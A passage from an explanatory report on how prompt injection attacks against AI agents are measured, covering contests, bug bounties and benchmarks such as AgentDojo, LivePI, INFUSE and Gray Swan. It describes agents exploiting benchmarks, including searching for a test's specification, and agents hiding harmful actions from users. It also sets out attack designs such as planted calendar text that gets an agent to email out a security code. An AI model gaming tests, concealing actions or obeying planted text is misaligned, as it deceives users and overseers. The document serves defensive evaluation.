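Pwn2Own has traditionally given each entrant three attempts within a fixed time slot, with the organisers judging on the spot. If the 2026 contest kept that limit, an attack with a 50% success rate would win 87.5% of the time and one with a 10% rate would win 27%. Three attempts therefore filter out unreliable attacks reasonably well but measure success rates very poorly. The limit does stop entrants from running an attack 50 times and showing the judges the best run.

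| Coding agent | Teams that tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | One failure and one duplicate; the rest were mostly new flaws |
| Claude Code | 4 | Two duplicates of flaws already shown at the contest |
| Cursor | 2 | Two full wins |

This result does not establish a failure rate of one in eleven for attacks on coding agents, because the entrants were a selected group. The organisers chose whom to admit from a record number of submissions across all categories, and more entrants than expected then withdrew. Trend Micro declined to speculate about why. Some may have withdrawn because their exploits no longer worked, in which case those failures happened before the contest and went uncounted, like a conference speaker's failed rehearsals.

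The flaws also differ from those in most prompt injection tests. Trend Micro traced them to powerful developer tools underneath the agents, and to agents asking users to accept risks the users may not be able to judge. An exploit of an ordinary software flaw like these may work every time, so one witnessed success is stronger evidence than it would be for an attack that depends on how a model responds to planted text.

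### Why programmes reject reports

A correct finding can still be rejected. At Generative Red Team 2, the rejected examples were often real failures that the panel already expected. Farley lost another chance at a bounty only because there was no time left to count the prompts and add the statistics. The table lists these reasons alongside those from vendors' own programmes.

| Reason | Example | What may still be true |
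|---|---|---|
| Known failure without a pattern | Most reports that the panel sent back in 2024 | The example is real, and a wider weakness may lie behind it |
| Data don't match the claim | Several reports that the panel spot-checked | Some other claim might fit the data |
| Success rate too low | Attacks below OpenAI's 50% threshold | The attack may harm many users or cause severe damage |
| Little demonstrated harm | Jailbreaks that make OpenAI's models use rude language | The same weakness might have worse effects elsewhere |
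| Intended behaviour | Lasting trust in a project folder, which Anthropic and Google declined to change | Users may not have understood what they were approving |
| Duplicate | Two of the Claude Code entries at Pwn2Own | The finding is sound, and someone else reached it first |

When two teams find the same flaw separately, they have come close to replicating each other's work. A contest or bounty usually pays the second team less or nothing, because the vendor has learned little new. The second report is still useful to anyone assessing the evidence, so organisers could publish the number of duplicate reports even while the details are secret.

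OpenAI's older security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That total doesn't show how many reports OpenAI rejected, or how many of those described attacks that worked too rarely to qualify.

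## How do agent benchmarks work, and what do they miss?

Bounties and contests pay people for successful attacks, so they produce little evidence about how well an agent does its ordinary work. A benchmark can measure both how often attacks succeed and how well the agent does that work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set out a design that later benchmarks mostly copy or try to improve on. CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on AgentDojo, and researchers still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes tests of 13 models from six providers in all of AgentDojo's settings.

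### One run of AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each setting consists of invented data and tools that read or change it. Everything stays inside the program, so no real emails are sent and no real money moves.

Each test pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. Suppose the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. The run has six steps:

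1. The benchmark software loads the simulated office, in which some pieces of text are placeholders for attacks.
2. It writes the planted instruction into a placeholder that the agent should come across during the task, such as the description of a calendar event. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it, which shows where the agent will look.
3. The model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools.
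4. The model calls the calendar tool, and the result includes the planted instruction along with the real appointments.
5. The model continues calling tools until it gives a final answer. If it follows the planted instruction, it will also search the inbox and send an email.
6. Two checking functions examine the answer and the state of the office. One checks the number of appointments, and the other looks for an email containing the code.

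The checking functions are ordinary code. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Pairing every user task in a setting with every attacker goal produces many tests from relatively little writing. The office setting had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 tests, and the four settings together had 629. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs. The same paper notes that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker goal as a normal request. If an agent can't book a hotel when the user asks it to, then failing to book one for an attacker isn't evidence that it's secure.

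In the 2024 tests, the strongest single attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o, but results varied widely. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, probably because attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, because it required the agent to do two unrelated harmful things and the agent often did only one. Small changes in wording could also halve the success rate.

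### Why one score isn't enough

Debenedetti and colleagues report three numbers: benign utility, utility under attack, and attack success rate. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of tests in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. The table shows invented results for five agents.

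| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Often misuses its tools | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| Capable, with a filter that blocks too much | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| Capable, with access only to the tools it needs | 83% | 78% | 6% |
| Capable, with no defence | 85% | 65% | 30% |

The agent that refuses everything has the best attack success rate (the last column), followed by the agent that isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. The agent with limited tools comes fourth, although it is clearly the best of the five for most purposes.

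In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. A program that scanned tool results for injections raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks. A better defence had the model choose its tools before it read any outside text, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. In 17% of the tests, though, the tools the user's task required were also enough for the attack.

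### A live machine and a terminal

A simulated office may leave out whatever makes a real product vulnerable. Two benchmarks were designed to be closer to real use. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) used real chat and email accounts, controlled by the researchers, to test OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that type commands in a terminal to edit files, install software and contact other computers.

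| | LivePI | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A rented server with test accounts for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance | An isolated container, a sealed-off copy of a small computer system, for each run |
| Where the planted text enters | Group chats, email, local documents, code repositories and public code-sharing posts | File names, file contents, settings files, terminal output and archives |
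| Attacks | 12 techniques and 5 goals, including stealing information and transferring money | 56 attacks in 5 categories, including stealing data and tampering with software supplies |
| Cases | 169 for each model | 40 tasks and 56 attacks, for up to 2,240 combinations per model; 26,220 runs without added defences |
| Models | 5 | 19 |
| How the researchers judged success | A language model, plus checks for real effects such as sent emails | A language model and a checking program, reported separately |
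| Attack success rate | 10.7% to 29.6% | 3.2% to 41.9% by the language model's count, with a mean of 19.6% |

The average success rates are similar, at about 22% in LivePI and 20% in INFUSE, but this is probably a coincidence because the models, attacks and agent software all differed.

LivePI's most useful result is a flaw in OpenClaw itself. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against all five models. Zhao and colleagues found that the software labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, but labelled web pages and files as tool results. A stranger in the chat could therefore give instructions that appeared to come from the user. A simulated inbox would have missed this flaw, and OpenClaw's developers could presumably fix it without changing the model.

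The flaw also affected the totals substantially. The lowest rate, 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, represents 18 successful attacks, 15 of them through group chat. Without the chat cases, its rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would still be 23%. Someone choosing a model for an agent that never joins group chats would learn more from the results for each entry route than from the total.

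In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as resistance, because a spending limit cut many of the runs short and the agent may have stopped before it reached the planted text. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and attackers succeeded in 26.3%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least a fifth of the runs GPT-5 completed the task and the attack also succeeded, and a user who checked only the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong.

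The choice of judge also changed which model looked more vulnerable. The language model counted 12.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 as successful, compared with 18.7% on Google's small Gemma-3-12B. The checking program counted 19.6% for GPT-5.4 and 11.8% for Gemma. Neither judge is clearly right. The program finds only the traces it is written to detect, while the language model tended to miss successful attacks when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with human judges. A panel of three language models agreed with human judges much more closely than the single model did, with a kappa of 0.92 against 0.53.

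Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their tests with a simple harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 (22%) worked again. The change of harness may not explain the whole drop, because some attacks that worked once would have failed on a second try anyway. But the result is a good reason not to apply INFUSE's rates to a commercial coding agent.

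### Which kinds of injection the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can have thousands of cases that all test much the same thing. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, a study mostly by researchers at Microsoft's security response centre and two universities, describe prompt injections by nine features, each with two possible values. They then sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP, which tests agents that browse the web. Most of the benchmarks were heavily weighted towards one value on five of the features:

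| Feature | What most of the benchmarks test | What few of them test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | The whole attack is in one place | The attack is split across several inputs |
| Visibility | The user could see the planted text | The text is hidden from the user |
| Readability | A person could understand the text | A person would have to decode or translate it first |
| Timing | The instruction applies immediately | The instruction applies only if some condition is met |
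| Lasting effect | The attack affects only the current task | The attack changes the agent's memory or settings for later tasks |

The other four features are whether the text comes from a source the system trusts, whether it relates to the user's topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only the content, and whether it leaves the user's task intact. These depend on the setting as well as the text. For example, a document might contain a line asking the reader to send a report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should only summarise that line, but it is a legitimate instruction if the user told the agent to follow the document. AgentDojo doesn't specify which sources the agent should trust, so Chang and colleagues couldn't classify its attacks by that feature.

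Specialized benchmarks fill some of the gaps. Two of the nine cover attacks on an agent's memory, and one covers attacks split into several pieces. But combinations of unusual features are often missing. Nine features with two values each make 36 pairs of features, and each pair has 4 combinations of values, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together missed 19 of these combinations (13%), including 15 of the 36 that combine two less common values (42%).

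A benchmark can be large without being varied. LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks from a public contest, has 208,095 samples but only four scenarios. An average over all the samples would be very precise but would cover only a narrow range of attacks.

Chang and colleagues also classified six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. By their labels, only one attack, which used a public GitHub issue to get at private code, has the usual benchmark value on all five features in the table. One of the others planted a false memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot that affected later conversations. Another, on the coding agent Devin, was split across two web pages. Researchers had therefore already demonstrated kinds of attack that most benchmarks omit. Chang and colleagues chose the six for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

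To see whether the gaps matter, the team took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office and had a language model rewrite them. Each new attack stayed on the user's topic, applied only under some condition, and altered content without adding any actions. The original cases never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, while 7 of the 40 new ones (17.5%) did. The new cases also separated defences that had looked equally good on the old ones:

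| Defence | Attack success on original cases | Attack success on new cases | User tasks completed on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, in which a language model removes injections | 0% | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a small model trained to detect injections | 0% | 7.5% | 40% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from reading outside text | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

With 40 cases, the difference between 7.5% and 2.5% is two attacks, so the security ranking is uncertain. The difference in usefulness is much larger. A company that can't accept an agent that fails most of its tasks would probably rule out CaMeL here, even though it has the lowest attack success rate.

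### Why fixed attacks lose force

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 against relying on static attacks, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, including ones aimed at a specific defence. Many researchers have used the supplied attacks anyway, because this lets them compare their results with earlier ones.

The warning soon proved correct. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simple defence that filters the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks, while the agents stayed useful. The researchers faulted the benchmarks for weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors instead of claiming to have solved the problem. They proposed a sequence of tests that starts with standard attacks and ends with adaptive ones.

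WASP has drawn similar criticism. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) needed to test a sandbox they had built to restrict what browser agents can do. They considered WASP the only open-source benchmark that tested hijacking of browser agents from start to finish, but found it too limited, with 21 attacker goals on two websites and two user tasks per site. When they reran its fixed attacks, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against each of the other four models. If only 7 attacks in 100 succeed without a defence, even a perfect defence can prevent only 7, and an ineffective one may appear to work by chance.

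Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts that carried out 12 of WASP's attacker goals directly, and the sandbox blocked all 12. Such a test won't go out of date when models get better at ignoring planted text, because it doesn't depend on fooling a model. But it tests only the sandbox, and all 12 goals required actions that the sandbox's rules prohibited. The sandbox would not stop an attacker who could do harm with permitted actions, such as posting an abusive comment through an agent that is allowed to comment.

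Attacks on chat models age in the same way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models with jailbreaks but didn't cover agents or indirect prompt injection. Its tests sometimes didn't reproduce the success rates that an attack's inventors had published. Some attacks were several years old, and the models in the original studies may have been easier to fool than newer ones. Other attacks worked well only on the model they were designed for. The original studies also defined success differently. Some counted any answer that wasn't an outright refusal, while others required an answer that fulfilled the harmful request.

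A published attack success rate of 80% may therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how vulnerable a current model is. A low rate on a current model is also hard to interpret, because the model may resist that kind of attack in general, or its developer may have trained it on the published examples.

### Keeping the attacks secret

MLCommons publishes its methods, overall results and broad categories of attack, but withholds the prompts, templates and code. Maple and colleagues explain that people could use this material to do harm with less effort, and that developers could tune their models to the known attacks without making them safer in general. Once prompts are public, it's also hard to establish that a model wasn't trained on them. MLCommons limited its first version to models with openly available weights, partly to control who kept copies of the prompts.

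The second reason, which is also why teachers keep exam questions secret, would apply even if every attack were harmless. MLCommons says authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full evidence, and that a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Everyone else has to trust its numbers, including its main result that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them.

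MLCommons also withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error. Its automated judge made more mistakes than MLCommons wanted, and each kind of harm had only 24 basic prompts. Withholding numbers that are too uncertain to be useful is good practice, but few conference speakers do it.

Designers of agent benchmarks face the same choice. Zhao and colleagues note that Gray Swan's agent benchmark, which Anthropic uses in its system cards, is mostly private for similar reasons. They released LivePI publicly, so other researchers can check and extend it, but its results will probably become less informative as developers learn from it.

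### Stale tasks, chance and cheating

Other parts of a benchmark go out of date besides its attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues mostly discuss benchmarks where agents do security work, such as finding flaws in software, but much of what they say also applies to tests of whether agents can be hijacked.

Researchers used some early network-intrusion datasets for more than a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. Benchmarks of software flaws are ageing in the same way, as developers fix the flaws and publish explanations that end up in the training data of new models. A later model may then score higher because its training data included the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that training on a benchmark's general format could also raise scores, even if the training data did not include the actual questions.

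One proposal is to update a benchmark's tasks over time, much as a consumer price index updates its basket of goods when people buy different things. If every task changed, nobody could tell whether a new score reflected the agent or the test. The proposal therefore keeps a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adds a second set that testers refresh from recent flaws and contests. If an agent's attack success rate falls from 20% to 2% on the stable set but stays near 20% on the refreshed one, its developer has probably made it resist the old attacks without doing much about new ones. If both rates fall, the improvement is more likely to be real.

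The most up-to-date test would use live products, as bug bounties do. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that this could damage working systems and would make results hard to compare over time.

Chance also affects results. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a small difference in an early one can change the result. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore want testers to run each task several times, which neither LivePI nor INFUSE did. Out of 169 cases per model in LivePI, attackers succeeded 46 times against GPT-5.3-Codex, 47 times against GLM-5 and 50 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second round of tests could easily rank the three differently. But repeating every case five times would have cost about five times as much, which is an obstacle with 19 models and more than 26,000 runs.

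An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that some agents, in a test of finding obscure facts online, realised they were being tested and searched the web for the test's specification. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) systematically audited 10 popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. They found 219 flaws and could get a nearly perfect score on 9 of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Broadly, the benchmarks failed to separate the agent from the scoring program, left answers within the agent's reach, or accepted results that the agent could alter.

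These benchmarks measure skill at tasks such as programming and web browsing, so the audit doesn't show that anyone's prompt injection results are wrong. It does matter for the usefulness score, because if an agent can fake a completed task, a defence that ruins its work might appear not to reduce its usefulness. In benchmarks that rely on a language model as judge, as LivePI and INFUSE partly do, planted text might also influence the judge, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out.

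Many of the flaws are fixable. Wang and colleagues repeatedly found and repaired flaws in four benchmarks with sound basic designs, which cut the share of tasks their tool could cheat on from nearly 100% to below 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an agent a budget, such as $10,000 of computing, to try to break a benchmark before anyone relies on it. They also recommend hiding random values where an honest agent has no reason to look, and throwing out the score if one of them appears in an agent's answer.

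### What benchmark authors choose

Benchmark authors can select their evidence, just as conference speakers can choose which run to show. The choice of attacks, models or baseline can make a weakness look larger or a defence look better. The main difference is that benchmark authors usually describe their choices, so a careful reader can allow for them.

Benchmark authors often choose attacks because they work. Maple and colleagues tried different versions of each jailbreak on three models and kept the versions that succeeded most often. This is reasonable because a real attacker would do the same. However, they reported that one of the three models was also among the eight they later tested, which may have made that model look worse than it was.

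Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that stopped every LivePI attack on GPT-5.3-Codex. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, it interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls. But they had added seven rules to protect the kinds of resources that their attacks targeted, such as the wallet and the firewall, and they say the result isn't evidence of general protection.

The choice of model can also decide the result. Chang and colleagues picked GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted all 40 original AgentDojo cases. Since none of those had succeeded, the new cases could not do worse. Seven successes are too many to attribute to chance, but testing a model that had failed some of the original cases would have shown more fairly how much harder the new ones were to resist.

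A benchmark's overall attack success rate depends partly on its mix of cases, which is easy to miss. Group chat makes up 15 of LivePI's 169 cases. If Zhao and colleagues had weighted group chat, email, documents, repositories and code-sharing posts equally, the same runs would have given an attack success rate of 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 10.7%. Nobody knows how often real attackers use each route, so neither weighting is wrong.

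Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a subset of INFUSE where attacks worked especially well, since a defence can't show a benefit where attacks already fail. Adding a warning about injections to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate on that subset from 58.2% to 14.3%, a fall of 43.9 percentage points. Across the whole benchmark, the average was only 19.6% without the warning, so it could have fallen by at most 19.6 points.

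## How have disclosed exploits been turned into rerunnable tests?

Most of the benchmarks described so far use flaws and attacks that their designers invented. Some researchers have instead rebuilt programs with disclosed flaws, built stand-ins for affected products they couldn't copy, and saved attacks that contestants wrote to win prizes. A vendor can also turn the reports it receives into private tests and run them before each release.

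### Rebuilding the vulnerable software

Anyone can usually still download the flawed version of an open-source agent. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues relied on this to build AgentXploit-Bench, a collection of 72 disclosed flaws in 12 open-source agent projects, which they published in September 2026.

They started with CVE entries and public security issues from 2023 to 2025. A language model helped narrow the list, and the researchers then checked each remaining flaw by hand against the code and the running program. They kept a flaw only if it met three conditions:

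- It allows concrete harm, such as running commands, reading files without permission or stealing data.
- Other people can run the vulnerable version, and everything it depends on, without a company's private systems.
- A verifier outside the agent can check whether the harm occurred, and gives the same answer every time.

Each test runs the vulnerable program in one container and the attacker in another. The attacker can use only the routes open to an outsider, such as a web request or an uploaded file. The verifier checks for traces of harm, such as the contents of a protected file, a changed database or an outgoing connection. Before adding a flaw to the benchmark, the researchers confirmed that a known exploit worked against the rebuilt program. A CVE entry can't guarantee this, because its description may be incomplete or the rebuilt program may behave differently from the original.

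The collection's 72 flaws are spread unevenly across 12 projects. GPT_Academic, an assistant for reading and writing research papers, accounts for 22 of them (31%). OpenClaw has ten, AgentScope nine, and LangChain and LobeChat eight each. The other seven projects have 15 in total.

Only 13 of the 72 flaws in AgentXploit-Bench begin with data the agent reads, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output. In the other 59, the attacker sends something directly to the program. Many of the 72 are ordinary programming errors, and some of the 13 may not require fooling a model, because a document can trigger an ordinary bug. The benchmark therefore covers flaws in agent software generally, and prompt injection is a small part of it.

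### What the AgentXploit-Bench scores measure

Liang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two automated systems that search for flaws. They gave both systems access to the projects' source code but not the locations of the flaws. AgentXploit, the researchers' own system, found and exploited 59.3% of the flaws on average over three runs. OpenAI's Codex, using the same language model, reached 38.4%, or 46.3% with a similar computing budget. On the 13 flaws that enter through data, AgentXploit averaged 59.0% and Codex 28.2%, though each of these flaws accounts for 7.7 percentage points. When the researchers supplied a description of the flaw, AgentXploit's success rate rose to 88.0%.

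These percentages measure how well the system finds flaws, not how well the agents resist attack. A known exploit worked on all 72 targets, so a score of 59.3% doesn't mean the agents resisted 40.7% of the attacks. If a better system scores 90% next year, the 12 projects won't have become less safe, because the versions in the benchmark never change.

The same researchers' results on AgentDojo show how much success rates depend on the attacker. With GPT-4.1 as the target in every test, AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time. AgentXploit's first attempts succeeded 48.0% of the time, rising to 79.2% after up to 50 rounds of revision.

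To measure resistance, testers would have to hold the attacker constant and vary the agent. They would keep the same flaw, entry route, harmful goal and number of attempts, and either use the same attack text or give an automated attacker the same budget for revising it. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the model, the agent's permissions, a defence or the software version. They would also need to record whether the agent still did its ordinary work.

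Testing an ordinary programming error would mostly give a yes-or-no result, as with the vulnerable and patched releases of Visual Studio. Running the patched version would also test the verifier, which should find no harm in that run.

For an attack that depends on how a model responds to planted text, the test would measure how often the attack succeeds. Testing 13 such flaws on five models, with 20 attempts each, would take 13 × 5 × 20 = 1,300 runs. That number is manageable, but 13 flaws are too few to rank similar models. Suppose nine of the flaws work against one model and only six of those nine work against another. Even if the two models were equally resistant, all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time.

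The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that a language model read about the flaws during training. To see how much this mattered, they took 20 of the flaws and renamed functions, removed comments and moved files in the affected programs. The share of flaws that AgentXploit located fell slightly, from 71.7% to 68.3%. With GPT_Academic excluded, AgentXploit exploited 24 of the remaining 50 flaws in one run and Codex exploited 14, so that project alone doesn't explain AgentXploit's lead.

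A rebuilt test also has only one right answer. AgentXploit found eight vulnerabilities that weren't among the 72 and got no credit for them, though a human who found them might have received a bounty.

### Attacks from an email contest

Researchers can also save the attacks and run them on later models. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a public contest to hijack an invented email assistant. Each contestant wrote an email for the assistant's mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The attack succeeded if no defence flagged it and the assistant sent an unrequested email to the right address with the right content. In the hardest scenario, the content had to include a profit forecast from another message.

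The LLMail-Inject organisers chose email partly because researchers had already hijacked real products through email, and they cite EchoLeak as an example. But the contest opened in December 2024, six months before EchoLeak became public, so it recreates a type of attack rather than that particular exploit.

In two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts, which included 208,095 unique attacks. The main phase had 40 combinations of scenario, defence and model, and fewer than 1% of its roughly 371,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers' published counts for each stage of an attack show that about 3,000 attempts succeeded completely. In another 21,400, the model issued the command the attacker wanted, but a defence had flagged the email. The defences therefore stopped about seven out of every eight attacks that would otherwise have worked.

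The organisers also counted how many attempts each team made before its first success. The average was 89 against text classifiers and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. These averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they probably understate how hard the stronger defences are to beat.

After the contest, the organisers replayed the attacks on models that contestants hadn't targeted. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, although attacks in older benchmarks had succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. The replays counted any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success, an easier standard than the contest's, so these figures aren't comparable with the contest's 1% success rate. But they show that attacks written by hundreds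 of people can expose weaknesses that a few standard templates miss.

Some of the attacks also worked outside the mailbox. When placed in a data file for a mock coding agent, they succeeded 37% of the time. The organisers then had a language model reword some attacks for other goals. The reworded attacks succeeded 28% of the time at uploading a file and 45% of the time at deleting calendar entries. All of these tests used GPT-4o, so they don't show whether the transferred attacks would work on newer models.

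The organisers acknowledge that the goals were narrow. Almost every contestant was trying to make an assistant send an email. The organisers argue that more goals would have left too few attacks on each of the 64 combinations in the two phases.

The contest organisers released the attacks, the contest software and four of the five kinds of defence. They withheld the fifth, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production, but published its classification of every submission. Other researchers can therefore recompute the published results, although they can't test new attacks on the complete set of defences. Contestants knew in advance that their submissions would become public.

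### The Gray Swan competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied covered a wider range of agents, with 464 people attacking 13 models. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers on its 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare and finance in 18 scenarios, wrote or reviewed code in 15, and operated a graphical interface in eight.

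Each scenario is a saved conversation that stops where the agent reads outside material. Contestants wrote the text planted in that material, and the model then had one turn to respond. Testers can easily rerun a scenario on another model because they need only the conversation and some simple tools, not a complete working product.

Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

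The published success rates count only attempts in which the agent also hid the harmful action, so they understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a published rate of 0.5% but took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Concealment matters if the user can still undo the action, but noticing that a password has been stolen helps the user only slightly.

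Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in the tool scenarios, 3.1% with graphical interfaces and 2.5% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues think the coding rate may be lower because they built those scenarios from real sessions, which look more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, an artificial setting can make a model look more vulnerable than it would be in real use. The researchers plan to use more real sessions and tools in future competitions.

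Gray Swan turned the results into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues reran these attacks on the 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition, but its rate in the rerun was 45%, lower than the rates for Qwen3 VL and one of Amazon's models. The rate for Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro was 16%.

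The change in ranking shows how much the results depend on which attacks testers save. Most of the saved attacks came from successes against weaker models, and only 44 came from successes against Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat resistant models transfer better to other models, so a benchmark with more of them would have been harder for every model.

The attacks are also less varied than you would expect from their number. One contestant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

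Gray Swan released the test software publicly but withheld most of the attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British and American government institutes received all of them. CAISI, the American institute, said it would use the data to improve its own security tests and to advise on future competitions. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

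The public set contains 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. They are useful for checking that the software runs correctly, but they should almost never succeed against a closed model from the competition, because Gray Swan chose them for having failed on those models.

Several participating developers had an interest in the results. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. Gray Swan reduced the scope for favouritism by hiding the models' names from contestants and showing the models in random order. It also asked developers to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models, so the results apply to the models and not to the complete products.

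### Stand-ins for closed products

Microsoft 365 Copilot could never have entered AgentXploit-Bench, because outsiders can't run it without Microsoft's servers. The alternative is to build something similar.

Reddy and Gujral wrote their EchoLeak case study entirely from public information, without reproducing the attack or running any experiments. They planned to release an open-source imitation of Copilot in which others could reproduce the leak and test defences against it.

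Reddy and Gujral don't appear to have released their imitation of Copilot. EIP's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page on a website that tracks exploit code, lists four public repositories for the flaw, and none of them is the imitation, though the list may be incomplete. Two of the repositories contain the same tool for finding signs of an attack in a company's records, one is a written analysis, and one tests chatbots for a similar kind of leak.

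The imitation would have been useful for checking their own advice. Their paper has a table that uses ticks and crosses to show which steps of the attack each of eight defences would stop. The caption calls the table theoretical, but the text describes the ticks as results from "our tests". With a working imitation, they or anyone else could have replaced the ticks with success rates.

Building an imitation involves a lot of guesswork. A researcher can connect an open model to an invented mailbox and some files in an afternoon. But EchoLeak also had to get past Microsoft's filters, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that outsiders don't know exactly how those work. The attack will succeed too easily if the imitation's filters are too weak, and never succeed if they are too strong. Outsiders can't adjust the filters by comparing them with the originals because Microsoft has fixed the product,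 though Microsoft could if it kept a copy of the earlier version.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) avoids this difficulty by imitating the services an agent connects to instead of one company's agent. It includes mock versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. These offer an agent the same tools as the real services, but the attacker controls some of what they return. Dingeto and Leeney cite EchoLeak and a 2024 Black Hat talk by Michael Bargury on stealing data through Copilot as evidence that the threat is real.

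The benchmark has 215 scenarios, and a language model writes a new attack for each run, with up to five tries. Attack success rates for eight models ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney say these rates are upper bounds because they used one of the tested models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to select the scenarios. The rates also include partial successes. Haiku 4.5 also judged the results. GPT-5.4 checked 178 of its verdicts and agreed with 92% of them on whether any harm had occurred.

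The paper is inconsistent about how to score runs in which the attacking model failed to produce a usable attack. One passage excludes them from the total, while another counts them as failures. Each model had at most 14 such runs, but the choice could change a model's success rate by five or six percentage points. Another team would need to know which rule to apply before comparing its results with the paper's.

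AgentRedBench keeps the general idea behind EchoLeak, that a message from outside can make an agent leak information. It doesn't reproduce Copilot's filters or permissions, so nobody could use it to check whether Microsoft's fix worked. It is better suited to comparing models that a company might connect to its own business software.

Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which sells such connections. Their paper also introduces a filter that cut the attacks' success rate by at least 75 percentage points on three models. They trained the filter on attacks from the benchmark, so that result would normally be unsurprising. As a fairer test, they left some services and types of attack out of the training, and the filter still worked on them.

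The software, the mock services and the filter are public, but the 215 scenarios are not. Researchers who want a score on the scenarios must go through the maintainers, who return only overall success rates. Withholding the scenarios keeps them out of future models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking individual cases for unrealistic scenarios or mistakes by the judge.

### Vendors' regression suites

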